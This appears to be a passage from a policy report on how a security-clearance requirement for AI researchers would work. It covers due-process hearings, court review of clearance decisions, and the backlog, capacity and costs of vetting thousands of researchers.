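In January 2021 the Department of Defense ordered DOHA to extend the contractor process to military and civilian staff and to intelligence access by September 2022. The department later chose a different plan, and from 8 December 2024 DCSA offered its own hearings to military personnel, civilian employees and contractors whose intelligence access it handled (DCSA, 2024). According to ClearanceJobs (2025), the important change was that people could have a hearing before the agency made its decision.

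On 6 February 2026 the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews, ended DCSA's new hearings after 14 months. His decision, published as the Department of War's (formerly the Defense Department's) *Legal Determination* (2026), found that Executive Order 12968 requires a hearing before someone other than the investigating agency, and DCSA is the government's main investigator. Matthews also found that DCSA had failed to respect people's right to a lawyer, let them present witnesses or give them the evidence in time. DCSA's *Security Review Proceedings FAQ* had told people they could bring a lawyer, so the agency evidently did not always follow its written rules.

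Matthews declared all decisions from these hearings void and sent the cases to DOHA. People who lost may get another chance if DCSA denied them due process. But people who won may have to go through a second hearing if DOHA finds a reasonable likelihood that an error harmed national security.

ClearanceJobs (2026) reports that a Justice Department opinion in May went further, also barring the Pentagon's intelligence agencies from holding the required hearings if they conducted part of the investigation. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if it investigated the engineer itself, someone else would presumably have to hear her case. This is a real improvement in independence, but it does not give her a right to cross-examine witnesses, and Matthews's memorandum leaves agency heads free to suspend access at any time.

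According to DOHA's *Personal Appearance Program*, military and civilian staff once again appear before a DOHA judge on appeal, and the judge only makes a recommendation.

### Where the protection fails

The government can suspend a clearance before any hearing. Under the contractor rules, two senior Pentagon officials must agree that the person poses an imminent threat. DOHA must then speed up the case, but the rules set no deadline. People with interim clearances, which the government can grant while an investigation continues, have even less protection because they have no right to a DOHA hearing if the clearance is withdrawn. AI companies that need to staff a project quickly would probably rely on interim clearances.

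GAO's 1993 testimony *Administrative Due Process* describes how the Defense and State departments suspended people for long periods without telling them why, and how some Defense Department suspensions never ended. The rules have changed since, but they still set no fixed limit on how long a suspension can last.

Delay can also have the same effect as a denial. The right to a hearing begins with a Statement of Reasons, and DCSA has no firm deadline for issuing one. Contractors complained in 2026 that they had no reliable timetable for resolving continuous-vetting alerts, according to ClearanceJobs. An engineer with an open alert can miss one project after another without receiving a decision she can appeal.

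Executive Order 10865 lets the head of a department deny or revoke access without a hearing if they decide that the normal procedures would endanger national security. Only the department head can exercise this power, and the decision is conclusive. The power could protect a spy inside a foreign government whom a hearing would expose, but a department head could also misuse it. In August 2026, former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall was preparing to join a lawsuit by people who say the Trump administration revoked their clearances without due process (Stassis, 2026, *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House*).

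Losing a sponsor is a less dramatic problem but could affect many more researchers. A contractor's case normally stops when the person no longer needs access to classified information. It continues only if a hearing has started, if DOHA has issued a decision, or if the government had suspended an existing clearance and the person asks in writing to continue the case.

Most AI researchers would be applying for the first time, so they would have no clearance to suspend. Suppose the engineer's company dismisses her four months after her Statement of Reasons because it needs someone on the project immediately. She may not have had a hearing by then. The software engineer in Jones's example waited at least six months for one because the shutdown cancelled the first date. If her hearing has not started, her case ends. The dismissed engineer would have no formal denial on her record, but she would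 have no chance to answer the allegations. A new employer would have to sponsor her from the beginning, and the same concerns would probably come up again.

Homeland Security officials told GAO that many employees resign before the department decides whether to revoke their clearances. The department does not count these cases as revocations, and in 2014 it could not say how many there were.

### Students and professors

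Academics need a sponsor too. The White House's *Executive Order 12829* (1993) covers classified information that the government releases to contractors, licensees and grant-holders. In practice, a university with a facility clearance would sponsor a professor or student who needed access for a classified contract or grant, but a mathematician with no such project would have no sponsor. If Congress wanted to clear academics who do privately funded research, it would have to name a sponsor for them and say who hears their appeals.

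For existing projects, the office that hears a challenge depends on which agency funds the work. Under agreements with the Pentagon, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hears industrial clearance cases for NASA and the National Science Foundation, among others. The Energy Department has its own Office of Hearings and Appeals, with similar procedures. An intelligence agency would handle challenges over access to its own secrets. Three professors in one computer science department could therefore have three different sets of rights. DOHA's rules also define an applicant as someone who needs access for a job "in the private sector", which fits poorly for a student on a fellowship or a professor at a state university.

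A doctoral student is especially vulnerable to delay. If she has two years left and her case takes 343 days from the Statement of Reasons, she loses almost half her remaining time. Her adviser may sensibly tell her to choose an unclassified topic, but then she no longer needs access and the case ends. The case also ends if her grant runs out before the hearing. A $16,000 legal bill could take several months of her stipend.

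A tenured professor can wait without losing their post or salary, because tenure protects both, but it does not protect a place on a classified project. The university can give the project to a colleague, and if it does so before the hearing starts, the professor's case ends as the student's did. The professor can still teach and publish other research, so the damage may be limited to a lost project and some gossip. A company researcher whose whole job is classified would be in much the same position as Greene.

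### The government's defence and proposed reforms

Under Executive Order 10865, a denial is a judgment about the national interest and "in no sense" a finding that someone is disloyal. The government does not regard it as a punishment, which is a fair reason not to require the criminal standard of proof. But losing a clearance can still end a person's job, as it did for Greene, whose employer had no other work for him.

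The argument for suspending people first and hearing them later is stronger. If an engineer appears from the logs to be copying model weights tonight, the company can't leave her access in place for nine months while a judge considers the evidence. But this only justifies a quick suspension followed by a quick hearing, not leaving her without an answer.

The Pentagon defends its separate appeal boards for different parts of the military. In June 2025 officials told GAO that merging them would take decisions about risk away from the organisations that bear the consequences. Those organisations know their own work best, but they may find it hard to reverse a colleague's decision.

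In 2014, GAO asked the Director of National Intelligence to consider whether everyone should go through the same process, with the same rules on when people are heard and whether they can question witnesses. It also asked for measures of the quality of revocation decisions. Bureaucracy Times' *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (2026) reports that both recommendations remain open in their twelfth year, although the director's office agreed with them. The office's officials said in 2014 that their own reviews had found no complaints about fairness. That is weak evidence, since people who resign or lose their sponsor have little reason to complain to an office that can't reopen their cases.

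A single process would not help the engineer if losing her job still ended her case. The contractor rules already let people with suspended clearances continue their cases after they lose their need for access. If the government required AI researchers to hold clearances, it could extend that right to first-time applicants who have received a Statement of Reasons. DOHA would have to decide some cases for applicants with no job waiting, but an employer could no longer end an appeal by firing the applicant.

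## What courts will review

If DOHA's Appeal Board rules against the San Francisco engineer, she can sue in federal court. A judge might consider whether officials followed their own rules or asked unconstitutional questions, but would almost certainly refuse to decide whether she is trustworthy. Judges have taken this position since 1988, when the Supreme Court decided the case of a labourer at a submarine base.

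### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

The Navy refused Thomas Egan the clearance he needed for his job at a facility in Washington State that services Trident missile submarines. He had convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, had left two older gun convictions off his job application, and had admitted to past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had already been punished for his crimes and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. The Navy stood by its decision and dismissed him in 1983.

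Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could not examine the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". An official who grants one is predicting how someone will behave, perhaps under blackmail. Blackmun thought an outside body without security expertise could not sensibly judge how much risk was acceptable. He also wrote that the president's control over secrets comes from the Constitution and so does not require permission from Congress.

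The board could still check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether Egan had received the procedure he was due, as Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in a later case (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Blackmun also left Congress free to provide for more review, but Congress has never done so for clearance decisions in general.

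### Constitutional claims

Less than four months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court gave a dismissed CIA technician more protection in *Webster v. Doe*. The technician had told the agency that he was gay, and the director fired him under a law that allowed dismissals whenever the director thought them advisable. The Court held that judges could not review whether the dismissal was advisable, but that they could hear his claim that it violated the Constitution because Congress had not clearly barred such claims.

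Lower courts disagree about whether the same is true of clearances. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, will hear some constitutional claims, but two scientists who brought such claims there lost. Ann Stehney, a mathematician at a research centre that worked for the NSA, lost her access to classified information because she refused a polygraph test. She pointed out that the NSA excused a few world-class mathematicians from the test. In 1996 the court ruled that this exemption was rational and that she had no constitutional right to her clearance.

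The other scientist, Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, was an Egyptian-born physicist at a laboratory that designs reactors for Navy ships. The Energy Department revoked his clearance in 2008, and he said the department was punishing him for criticising the FBI and American foreign policy. The Third Circuit ruled against him in 2010. The department could always answer that it would have revoked the clearance anyway for security reasons, and the court could not test that answer without judging those reasons.

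In Washington, a researcher would have even less chance. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then fired him because his job required a clearance, according to Judge Katsas in *An opinion was released in case 20-5221, Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*. Lee said the real reasons were his race, his national origin and things he had said. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, one test ended when he refused to answer more questions about information he had shared with the media.

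In October 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that *Egan* barred all of Lee's claims. The court had previously left open whether the bar extended to constitutional claims, according to *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a *Stanford Law Review* symposium. The judges said *Webster* did not apply because it concerned an agency head's statutory power to fire people rather than clearance decisions, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

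Most people who fail a screening polygraph are innocent, so a loyal AI researcher could easily end up in Lee's position, unable to get a judge in Washington to consider whether the examiner was prejudiced.

The D.C. Circuit does allow challenges to how the government reaches a decision. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), it agreed to consider whether questions on a vetting form violated people's privacy and their right not to incriminate themselves. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), it said an FBI employee could bring a discrimination claim if colleagues had prompted an investigation of him by knowingly reporting false information. Under these cases, the engineer could object to a question about her therapy, but not to the conclusion an adjudicator drew from her answer.

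A researcher who loses her job after being denied a clearance might have more success suing her company than the government. Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, lost his job at the defence contractor Raytheon after the government denied him a clearance. He said Raytheon had kept other engineers who did not have one. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a court could examine whether Raytheon really required clearances for the job, because this did not mean reviewing the government's decision about Zeinali.

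### Jobs without access to secrets

*Egan* concerned a job that required a clearance. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Merit Systems Protection Board, extended the ruling to employees who had no access to classified information. The Defense Department had found two employees ineligible for "sensitive" positions. It suspended Rhonda Conyers, an accounting technician, indefinitely and demoted Devon Northover, who worked for the agency that runs supermarkets on military bases.

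The court ruled 7–3 that the board could not review the reasons for these decisions either. The majority argued that an employee can damage national security without seeing a secret document. For example, unusual orders of sunglasses and rehydration drinks at a base supermarket could suggest that a unit was about to leave for somewhere hot. The dissenters thought the court was taking away a right of appeal that Congress had given to federal employees.

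The government would probably cite *Conyers* if it required vetting for unclassified AI work. An engineer who can copy model weights could do more harm than a supermarket employee. But Conyers and Northover worked for the government, so *Conyers*, like *NASA v. Nelson*, would be a weaker precedent for private research at Anthropic or a university.

### Mark Zaid and the law firms

Mark Zaid is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, including the one whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump told every agency to revoke the clearances of Zaid and several other people he named. Zaid had held a clearance for more than 20 years. The government admitted that it had given him none of the usual process, but argued that courts could not review the decision.

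Ali disagreed, and on 23 December 2025 he ordered the government not to enforce Trump's memorandum against Zaid while the case continued. He accepted that he could not judge whether Zaid was a security risk, but no official had individually assessed that risk, so he had no such judgment to review. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for representing clients it disliked. He also found that it had probably violated due process by publicly accusing Zaid of disloyalty and shutting him out of his profession without giving him a chance to respond.

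In February the Justice Department asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse the order restoring Mark Zaid's clearance, arguing that the Constitution leaves clearance decisions to the executive branch (Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026)). The court heard the appeal on 14 May alongside four similar cases, in which four trial judges had blocked Trump's orders to suspend clearances held by lawyers at Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey. The department said in March that it would drop the law-firm appeals, but then decided to continue them (Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*).

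At the hearing, the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, argued that courts could not review even an order denying clearances to all Asians or all Catholics (Curriden, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*, 2026). Paul Clement, representing the firms, said Trump had skipped the careful 13-step analysis that officials normally carry out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026).

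If the D.C. Circuit accepts the government's position, a president could bar everyone of Chinese descent from cleared AI work, and the courts could not intervene. The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed* calls the government's reading of *Egan* a fundamental mistake, and the reading does stretch a ruling about the powers of an employment board. But *Lee* already supports much of the government's position, and the three judges cannot simply ignore it.

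As of early December, the D.C. Circuit does not seem to have decided Zaid's appeal.

Even if Zaid wins, others may benefit little. In January the government said it would obey Ali's order, but did not rule out agencies trying to revoke his clearance again (Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*). An agency that wanted to get rid of an outspoken AI researcher could give her a questionnaire, an investigation and a hearing, then deny her clearance because she has a brother in Shanghai. She would struggle to prove in court that the brother was an excuse.

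### Two other rulings in 2026

In April, the Seventh Circuit decided the case of a former Department of Homeland Security employee who said his clearance had stalled because officials were retaliating against him for complaining of disability discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that he lost, but that the judges called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit". A court therefore has the power to hear such a case, even though *Egan* may prevent it from ruling for the employee. The difference is mostly technical, but a judge need not raise a nonjurisdictional limit if the government's lawyers fail to do so.

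The Fourth Circuit was more sympathetic to intelligence officers who had lost their jobs because of assignments related to diversity and accessibility. In July a divided panel upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let them appeal their dismissals internally, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. Walker (2026), in *Trump Administration Suffers Major Court Blow*, counts 19 officers.

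This case was about dismissals, so it resembles *Webster* more than *Egan*. It suggests that intelligence agencies cannot always avoid their own appeal procedures by citing national security. The government has asked the full Fourth Circuit to reconsider (Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*), and no outcome seems to have been reported.

### If a clearance became a licence to work

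Egan, Conyers and Lee all worked for the government. If Congress required a clearance for anyone who trains large models, it would be licensing a private occupation, and courts have deferred less to the government when it did something similar.

In the early 1950s the Coast Guard screened sailors on merchant ships and workers in ports to keep out Communists who might commit sabotage. Private companies employed these people, but anyone the Coast Guard considered a security risk could no longer do the work. It did not tell the sailors what they had supposedly done or who had accused them. In *Parker v. Lester* (1955), the Ninth Circuit held that this violated due process. The judges considered a person's freedom to follow a private occupation more deserving of protection than a government employee's wish to keep a job. They allowed the screening itself but required the Coast Guard to tell people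 enough about the accusations to answer them.

The Supreme Court dealt with the same programme in *Schneider v. Smith* (1968). The Coast Guard had refused to process an application from Herbert Schneider, a ship's engineer who had once belonged to the Communist Party, because he would not answer all its questions about his politics. The Court ruled that Congress had authorised measures against sabotage but had not given the Coast Guard power to investigate people's beliefs. An agency that relied on a vague law to ask AI researchers about their politics or membership of protest groups could lose in court for the same reason.

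*United States v. Robel* (1967) concerned a law that Congress had written much more explicitly. Eugene Robel was a machinist at a private shipyard in Seattle and a member of the Communist Party. After the defence secretary listed the shipyard as a defence facility, prosecutors charged Robel with working there. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it covered all party members in every kind of job, whether or not they supported the party's illegal aims or could do any damage. Chief Justice Earl Warren added that Congress could still keep dangerous people out of sensitive positions with a narrower law.

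*Robel* would not automatically defeat an AI clearance law, because it concerned political membership, whereas a clearance decision considers each person individually. But it suggests that Congress should explain why each job needs vetting. In the narrow scenario of 500 people, the government could point to the weights or secret mathematics that each person can access. Justifying the vetting would be much harder in the broad scenario, where a student building a better translation program might need the same clearance as someone breaking encryption.

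These cases are old, and the government could cite newer ones. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), the Ninth Circuit held that a contractor's employee had no constitutional right to a clearance, and therefore none to a job that required one. The reasoning makes sense for classified work, since people can practise most professions without doing any. But it would become circular if applied to a whole occupation, because Congress could remove constitutional protection from any kind of work, including journalism or medicine, just by requiring a clearance for it.

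Pilots already work under something like this system. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), two Saudi pilots challenged the loss of their American pilot certificates after officials judged them a security threat. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the decision, which it would not have done for a clearance, but it relied partly on classified evidence the pilots could not see, and it ruled against them. A judge hearing a challenge over an AI licence could well do the same, reading the secret file and deferring to the government's view of it.

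Courts remain willing to defer to the government on AI. In September 2026 a divided D.C. Circuit panel found the Pentagon justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). But that dispute was about what the Pentagon buys, not whom Anthropic can employ for its own research.

Courts would probably not apply *Egan* unchanged to a licensing system for private, unclassified research. Its strongest justification is the president's authority over government secrets, and a company's training method is not a government secret. Courts would probably still defer to officials' predictions about who is dangerous, but they would have more reason to require a fair procedure. Congress could settle much of the uncertainty by writing into the law a right for researchers to appeal to a federal court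 and a standard for judges to apply.

The government could also avoid much of this by working through the companies. The Constitution restricts the government, so if a company chose to dismiss a researcher after a confidential government recommendation, she would first have to show that officials were responsible for the dismissal. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials cannot pressure private companies into punishing someone's speech. But the researcher would need evidence of the pressure, and she might not be able to see the recommendation.

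### What procedure a researcher would be owed

If a court found that a licensing law did affect a researcher's liberty, it would turn to a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had complained that the government stopped his disability benefits without a hearing. The Supreme Court said judges should weigh three things:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
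- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because he could get a hearing later and recover any missed payments, and because the decision to end his benefits depended mostly on medical reports, which an earlier hearing would do little to improve.

In the broad case, a new law could require a citizen who has studied machine learning for ten years to hold a clearance, and could let officials refuse it with a short letter and no hearing. If they refused, she would lose far more than a single job, because no company or university could employ her to do the same research. Winning later would not fully repair the damage, since a year away from such a fast-moving field could leave her badly out of date. She could still earn a good living writing other software, as the government would point out, but Greene could still earn a living as a draftsman, and the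 Supreme Court took his loss very seriously.

The chance that officials wrongly refused a researcher a clearance depends on their reason. If a former colleague falsely accused her of selling code, a hearing could be very valuable, because she could question him and produce records that contradict him. It would help much less if the problem was a brother at a Chinese military institute. The two sides would agree on where he worked and dispute only how much risk that created. The government could reasonably argue that a judge cannot predict that risk any better than a security officer can.

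The government's interest is also substantial, because one bad decision could give a foreign state a dangerous technology. A rough calculation can compare the cost of hearings with their benefit to researchers. At a 2 per cent denial rate, officials would refuse 600 of the 30,000 researchers. Suppose each hearing cost the government $20,000 and one in ten researchers won. The hearings would cost $12 million and restore 60 careers, at $200,000 each. If being shut out of the field cost each of those researchers $150,000 a year, the benefit would exceed the cost after 16 months.

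But if 4 of the 600 were insiders and won just as often as everyone else, there would be about a 34 per cent chance that at least one regained access. All these figures are assumptions. A government lawyer would argue that this risk outweighs the 60 careers, especially if the secret was a method for building a very dangerous system. The researcher's lawyer would reply that a hearing ought to do better than chance at distinguishing the innocent from the guilty, and that the government could keep monitoring everyone it cleared. Both arguments have merit, but their relative strength depends heavily on what the researcher could steal. The case for restricting hearings is therefore much weaker for a typical university researcher than for someone with access to model weights.

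A likely compromise would let officials suspend an engineer's access immediately but require them to give her reasons, unclassified evidence and a prompt hearing before making the refusal final. The D.C. Circuit required part of this in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The court applied the *Mathews* test and held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it, although the president could still make the final decision. An engineer's career seems to warrant at least as much protection as the company's property.

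A hearing would not help the roughly 9,900 non-citizens in the broad case, who would have to challenge the citizenship rule itself. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), five Chinese immigrants in San Francisco persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down a rule that kept non-citizens out of most federal jobs. The Court objected mainly because the Civil Service Commission, which managed federal employment, had made the rule by itself. President Ford reimposed the ban by executive order within months, and lower courts upheld it. A citizens-only rule for private research might face closer scrutiny because it would affect people's freedom to work outside government, but it would be much more likely to survive if it came from Congress rather than the NSA.

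## Whether the system could handle the load

Any new right to a hearing would add work to a clearance system that already takes months to process an ordinary case. Every applicant waits in separate queues for initiation, investigation and adjudication, and some people also wait for a polygraph test, follow-up on an alert, or an appeal.

| Stage | What happens | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The applicant fills in the questionnaire and DCSA checks the paperwork | 20 days on average |
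| Investigation | Investigators check records and interview people | 97 days on average |
| Adjudication | An official decides on the file | 126 days on average |
| Polygraph | An examiner tests people who need certain kinds of access | No published waiting time |
| Follow-up of alerts | Investigators look into problems that continuous vetting has found | 27,000 cases pending |
| Appeal | A DOHA judge decides a contested case | No official average; 266 and 343 days in two known cases |

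The averages, which add up to 243 days, are for company employees seeking a Top Secret clearance and come from a DCSA briefing reported by ClearanceJobs. A Secret clearance took 197 days, including 59 for investigation and 117 for adjudication.

DCSA's prices suggest that a file spends most of the adjudication stage waiting. For the year from October 2026, DCSA (2025) charges $5,890 for a Top Secret investigation alone and $6,240 for one with adjudication, so adjudication adds $350. If an adjudicator's time costs $90 an hour, $350 pays for about four hours' work in a stage that takes 126 days. Hiring investigators would therefore do little for these applicants unless DCSA also hired adjudicators, because files would only reach the longer adjudication queue sooner.

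### Counting the backlog

The Performance Accountability Council's latest available figures seem to be those for April to June 2026. Its main report puts DCSA's pending investigations at about 121,000, while its supplement puts them at more than 152,000. According to a footnote in the supplement, the count covers only initial cases. But the Council also attributes the increase there largely to alerts that need investigation, which rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. Subtracting those 27,000 from 152,000 leaves about 125,000, close to the main report's figure, so the larger count probably includes the alerts and the smaller one probably doesn't.

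Both totals are low by past standards. *Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026), testimony to Congress from DCSA's acting director at the time, gives an inventory of 725,000 in April 2018, just over 290,000 in September 2024 and a record low of about 100,000 in January 2026.

The backlog of alerts is more worrying. According to Overbaugh, DCSA carried out 7,600 investigations focused on specific issues in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, 27,000 cases would take about three and a half years. DCSA may count the two kinds of case differently, and it can move staff to the problem, but its current capacity for this work is small.

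The council has also changed how it measures speed, and now counts every case. Under a method that Congress set in 2004, agencies reported the average for only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. By that older measure, the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* reported the fastest investigations in over a decade.

According to the Performance Accountability Council, investigations for high-risk positions, which include those with Top Secret clearances, averaged 67 days in April to June by the old method and 82 by the new one. Because the old method leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, that tenth must have averaged about 217 days (0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 217 = 82). The San Francisco engineer, with her Toronto doctorate and Canadian shares, could easily be in that tenth.

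The change also makes trends hard to follow. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for an industry Top Secret case in the last quarter of 2025, but that figure covers only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. The later figure of 243 days therefore doesn't show that the process slowed.

### The three cases in the queue

Suppose everyone in the three cases needs a Top Secret clearance, and a third cannot apply because they are non-citizens. DCSA completed 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal year 2025, or about 391 a day. The table assumes DCSA could complete 10 per cent more than it does now.

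| | Narrow | Laboratory | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 500 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Citizens who can apply | 335 | 3,350 | 20,100 |
| Share of a year's Top Secret investigations | 0.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| Time to investigate them with the spare capacity | 9 days | 3 months | 17 months |
| Examiners needed to test everyone in a year, at 300 tests each | 1 | 11 | 67 |
| New alerts per quarter at 1.13 per hundred | 4 | 38 | 227 |
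| Statements of Reasons, if 2% receive one | 7 | 67 | 402 |

Even if all 30,000 researchers could apply, they would add only about 5 per cent to the 569,200 Secret and Top Secret investigations that DCSA did in 2025. The 335 applicants in the narrow case amount to less than a day's Top Secret work, so DCSA could process them first with little delay for other applicants.

The broad case would strain the system if everyone applied at once. At 391 cases a day and 82 days each, DCSA has roughly 32,000 Top Secret investigations under way at any time. Adding 20,100 would increase that by more than 60 per cent. Congress could avoid most of the strain by phasing in the requirement over three years, which would add less than 5 per cent to each year's intake.

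The number of difficult cases would limit the system more than the total number of applicants. About 9,600 of the broad case's 20,100 applicants would be naturalised citizens, many with parents, property or long periods of residence abroad. An investigator can visit a landlord in Oakland, but confirming where someone lived in Chengdu 12 years ago may take months or be impossible. If half of the naturalised citizens needed an investigation focused on a specific issue, DCSA would have to conduct 4,800 more of these investigations, a 63 per cent increase on its 2025 total. This comparison may exaggerate the burden, since DCSA can check some foreign ties within the ordinary investigation, but it suggests that counting applicants alone would badly underestimate the work.

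Specialist staff could also run short. The broad case would need 67 polygraph examiners for a year, and each new examiner needs months of training. At the sensitive setting, about 16 per cent of those tested, or some 3,200 people, would fail and need further investigation. DOHA would have to issue about 400 extra Statements of Reasons, an increase of roughly a quarter over its estimated annual total, which is based on old figures. In the laboratory case, the increase would be only about 4 per cent.

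The requirement would also create new cases every year. If a fifth of the laboratory staff left each year and the companies grew by another fifth, they would need about 1,340 new clearances annually. That is still less than 1 per cent of DCSA's Top Secret work.

### What it would cost

The published fees are fairly modest. Besides the $6,240, DCSA charges $990 if an investigation requires coverage abroad, $74 for a check of foreign risks, and $94.80 a year for continuous vetting. The table gives rough first-year costs in millions of dollars, and everything in it except the fees is based on assumptions.

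| Item | Assumption | Narrow | Laboratory | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCSA fees | Half of applicants need the two foreign checks | 2.3 | 23 | 138 |
| Extra adjudicators | 20 hours at $100 for each naturalised citizen | 0.3 | 3.2 | 19 |
| Polygraph examiners | $200,000 each per year | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13 |
| Secure rooms | $50,000 per cleared person | 16.8 | 168 | 1,005 |
| Idle salaries | Half of pay for 243 days | 44.6 | 446 | 1,338 |
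| Total | | 64 | 642 | 2,513 |

The salary estimate uses average pay of $400,000 in the narrow and laboratory cases and $200,000 in the broad case, which includes students. It assumes that people waiting for a clearance do other work worth half as much to their employer.

Waiting and secure rooms account for more than 90 per cent of the total cost in every case. If the work stayed unclassified, the companies would not need the rooms. If existing staff could also keep working during the investigation, the broad case would cost about $170 million instead of $2.5 billion. The cost also depends on the clearance level. A Secret investigation with adjudication costs $735, so 20,100 of them would cost about $15 million before any foreign checks.

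The Defense Department normally pays the investigation fees for its contractors' employees, while the companies pay for idle staff. Employing too few adjudicators would therefore cost the companies much more than it saved the government.

New secure sites would also create work for a different part of DCSA, which reviews security at the premises of cleared companies. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counts more than 4,600 of these reviews in fiscal year 2025, along with over 800 security violations. Five AI companies would hardly affect that workload, but a broad rule could bring in dozens of university departments that have never handled classified material.

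### An unfinished computer system

DCSA would have to take on these researchers while replacing the software that runs the whole clearance process. The Defense Department started developing the National Background Investigation Services, or NBIS, in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. By the end of fiscal year 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion, including $1.3 billion to keep the old systems running, according to Czyz. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

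DCSA paused development of NBIS in early 2024 after missing several deadlines, then decided to modernise the old systems instead of building everything from scratch. GAO now considers the cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule. DCSA hasn't worked out the project's critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay would postpone completion, or analysed the risk of delay across the whole programme. Officials told GAO that their method of developing software in small steps works better without these exercises. This is hard to accept, because between April 2025 and January 2026 the government postponed at least 46 per cent of the milestones that depend on NBIS.

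DCSA aims to finish developing NBIS by September 2027 and switch off the old systems the following year. If Congress passed a clearance law in 2027, the first applications could arrive during the changeover. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said delays to NBIS had already disrupted their continuous vetting.

Overbaugh was even blunter than GAO. He told Congress that earlier leaders' testimony had been "too rosy" and that DCSA was going through an identity crisis. The agency has since gained a permanent director, Joseph Tonon, and its investigations have become faster despite the software problems and delays with NBIS.

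It is hard to know how much better, because the government's figures are poor. The GAO audit that found most of the clearance data unreliable covered seven agencies, which together report on over 90 per cent of clearance holders. GAO judged 86 per cent of the timeliness statistics inaccurate or incomplete, along with 77 per cent of those on investigations and 42 per cent of those on adjudications. It attributed most of the timeliness errors to a faulty calculation method that affected 95 per cent of clearances. As a result, many of the figures that Congress and the public received for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was.

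Agencies have corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards, so the 2026 averages should be more accurate. But GAO also asked the Director of National Intelligence's office to set up a process for checking the data, and the office neither agreed nor disagreed. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reports that GAO was still pressing the office to act on personnel vetting in July 2026. Congress would need a more trustworthy measure of how many cases DCSA can finish in a year before it set a deadline for clearing thousands of researchers.

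### Letting people start early

The quickest way to reduce the burden of waiting is to let people start work before the investigation ends. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of the workers the government vets can start after a preliminary decision. To make that decision, officials check that the questionnaire raises no concerns, check fingerprints and search the records most likely to reveal a problem. For high-risk positions, preliminary decisions took an average of 24 days in mid-2026.

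The 80 per cent estimate covers many jobs that involve no classified information, and only about half of agencies supplied data, so it doesn't mean that four out of five AI researchers could get early access to secrets. DCSA plans to use automated rules to grant more interim Secret clearances, but the most sensitive AI work would probably require Top Secret.

A preliminary check can clear a spy with good credit and no arrests, who might then have about seven months of access before an official makes the final decision. It can also hold back loyal people with complicated lives. Mei, the engineer with parents in Chengdu, could wait eight months for a full investigation while a colleague born in Ohio starts within a month. If interim clearances went mainly to people without foreign relatives, naturalised citizens would bear most of the delay.

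The risk of early access also depends on how long the person has worked at the company. An insider who has been at an AI company for three years has already had plenty of time to copy files, so another eight months adds relatively little risk, but it could add much more if the person joined last week.

If researchers get access before their full check is finished, someone must also withdraw it when the check goes badly. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports that auditors found the Transportation Security Administration had failed to enforce its screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them. These badges are not clearances, but a company with thousands of interim clearances could make the same mistake.

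### Automating the decisions

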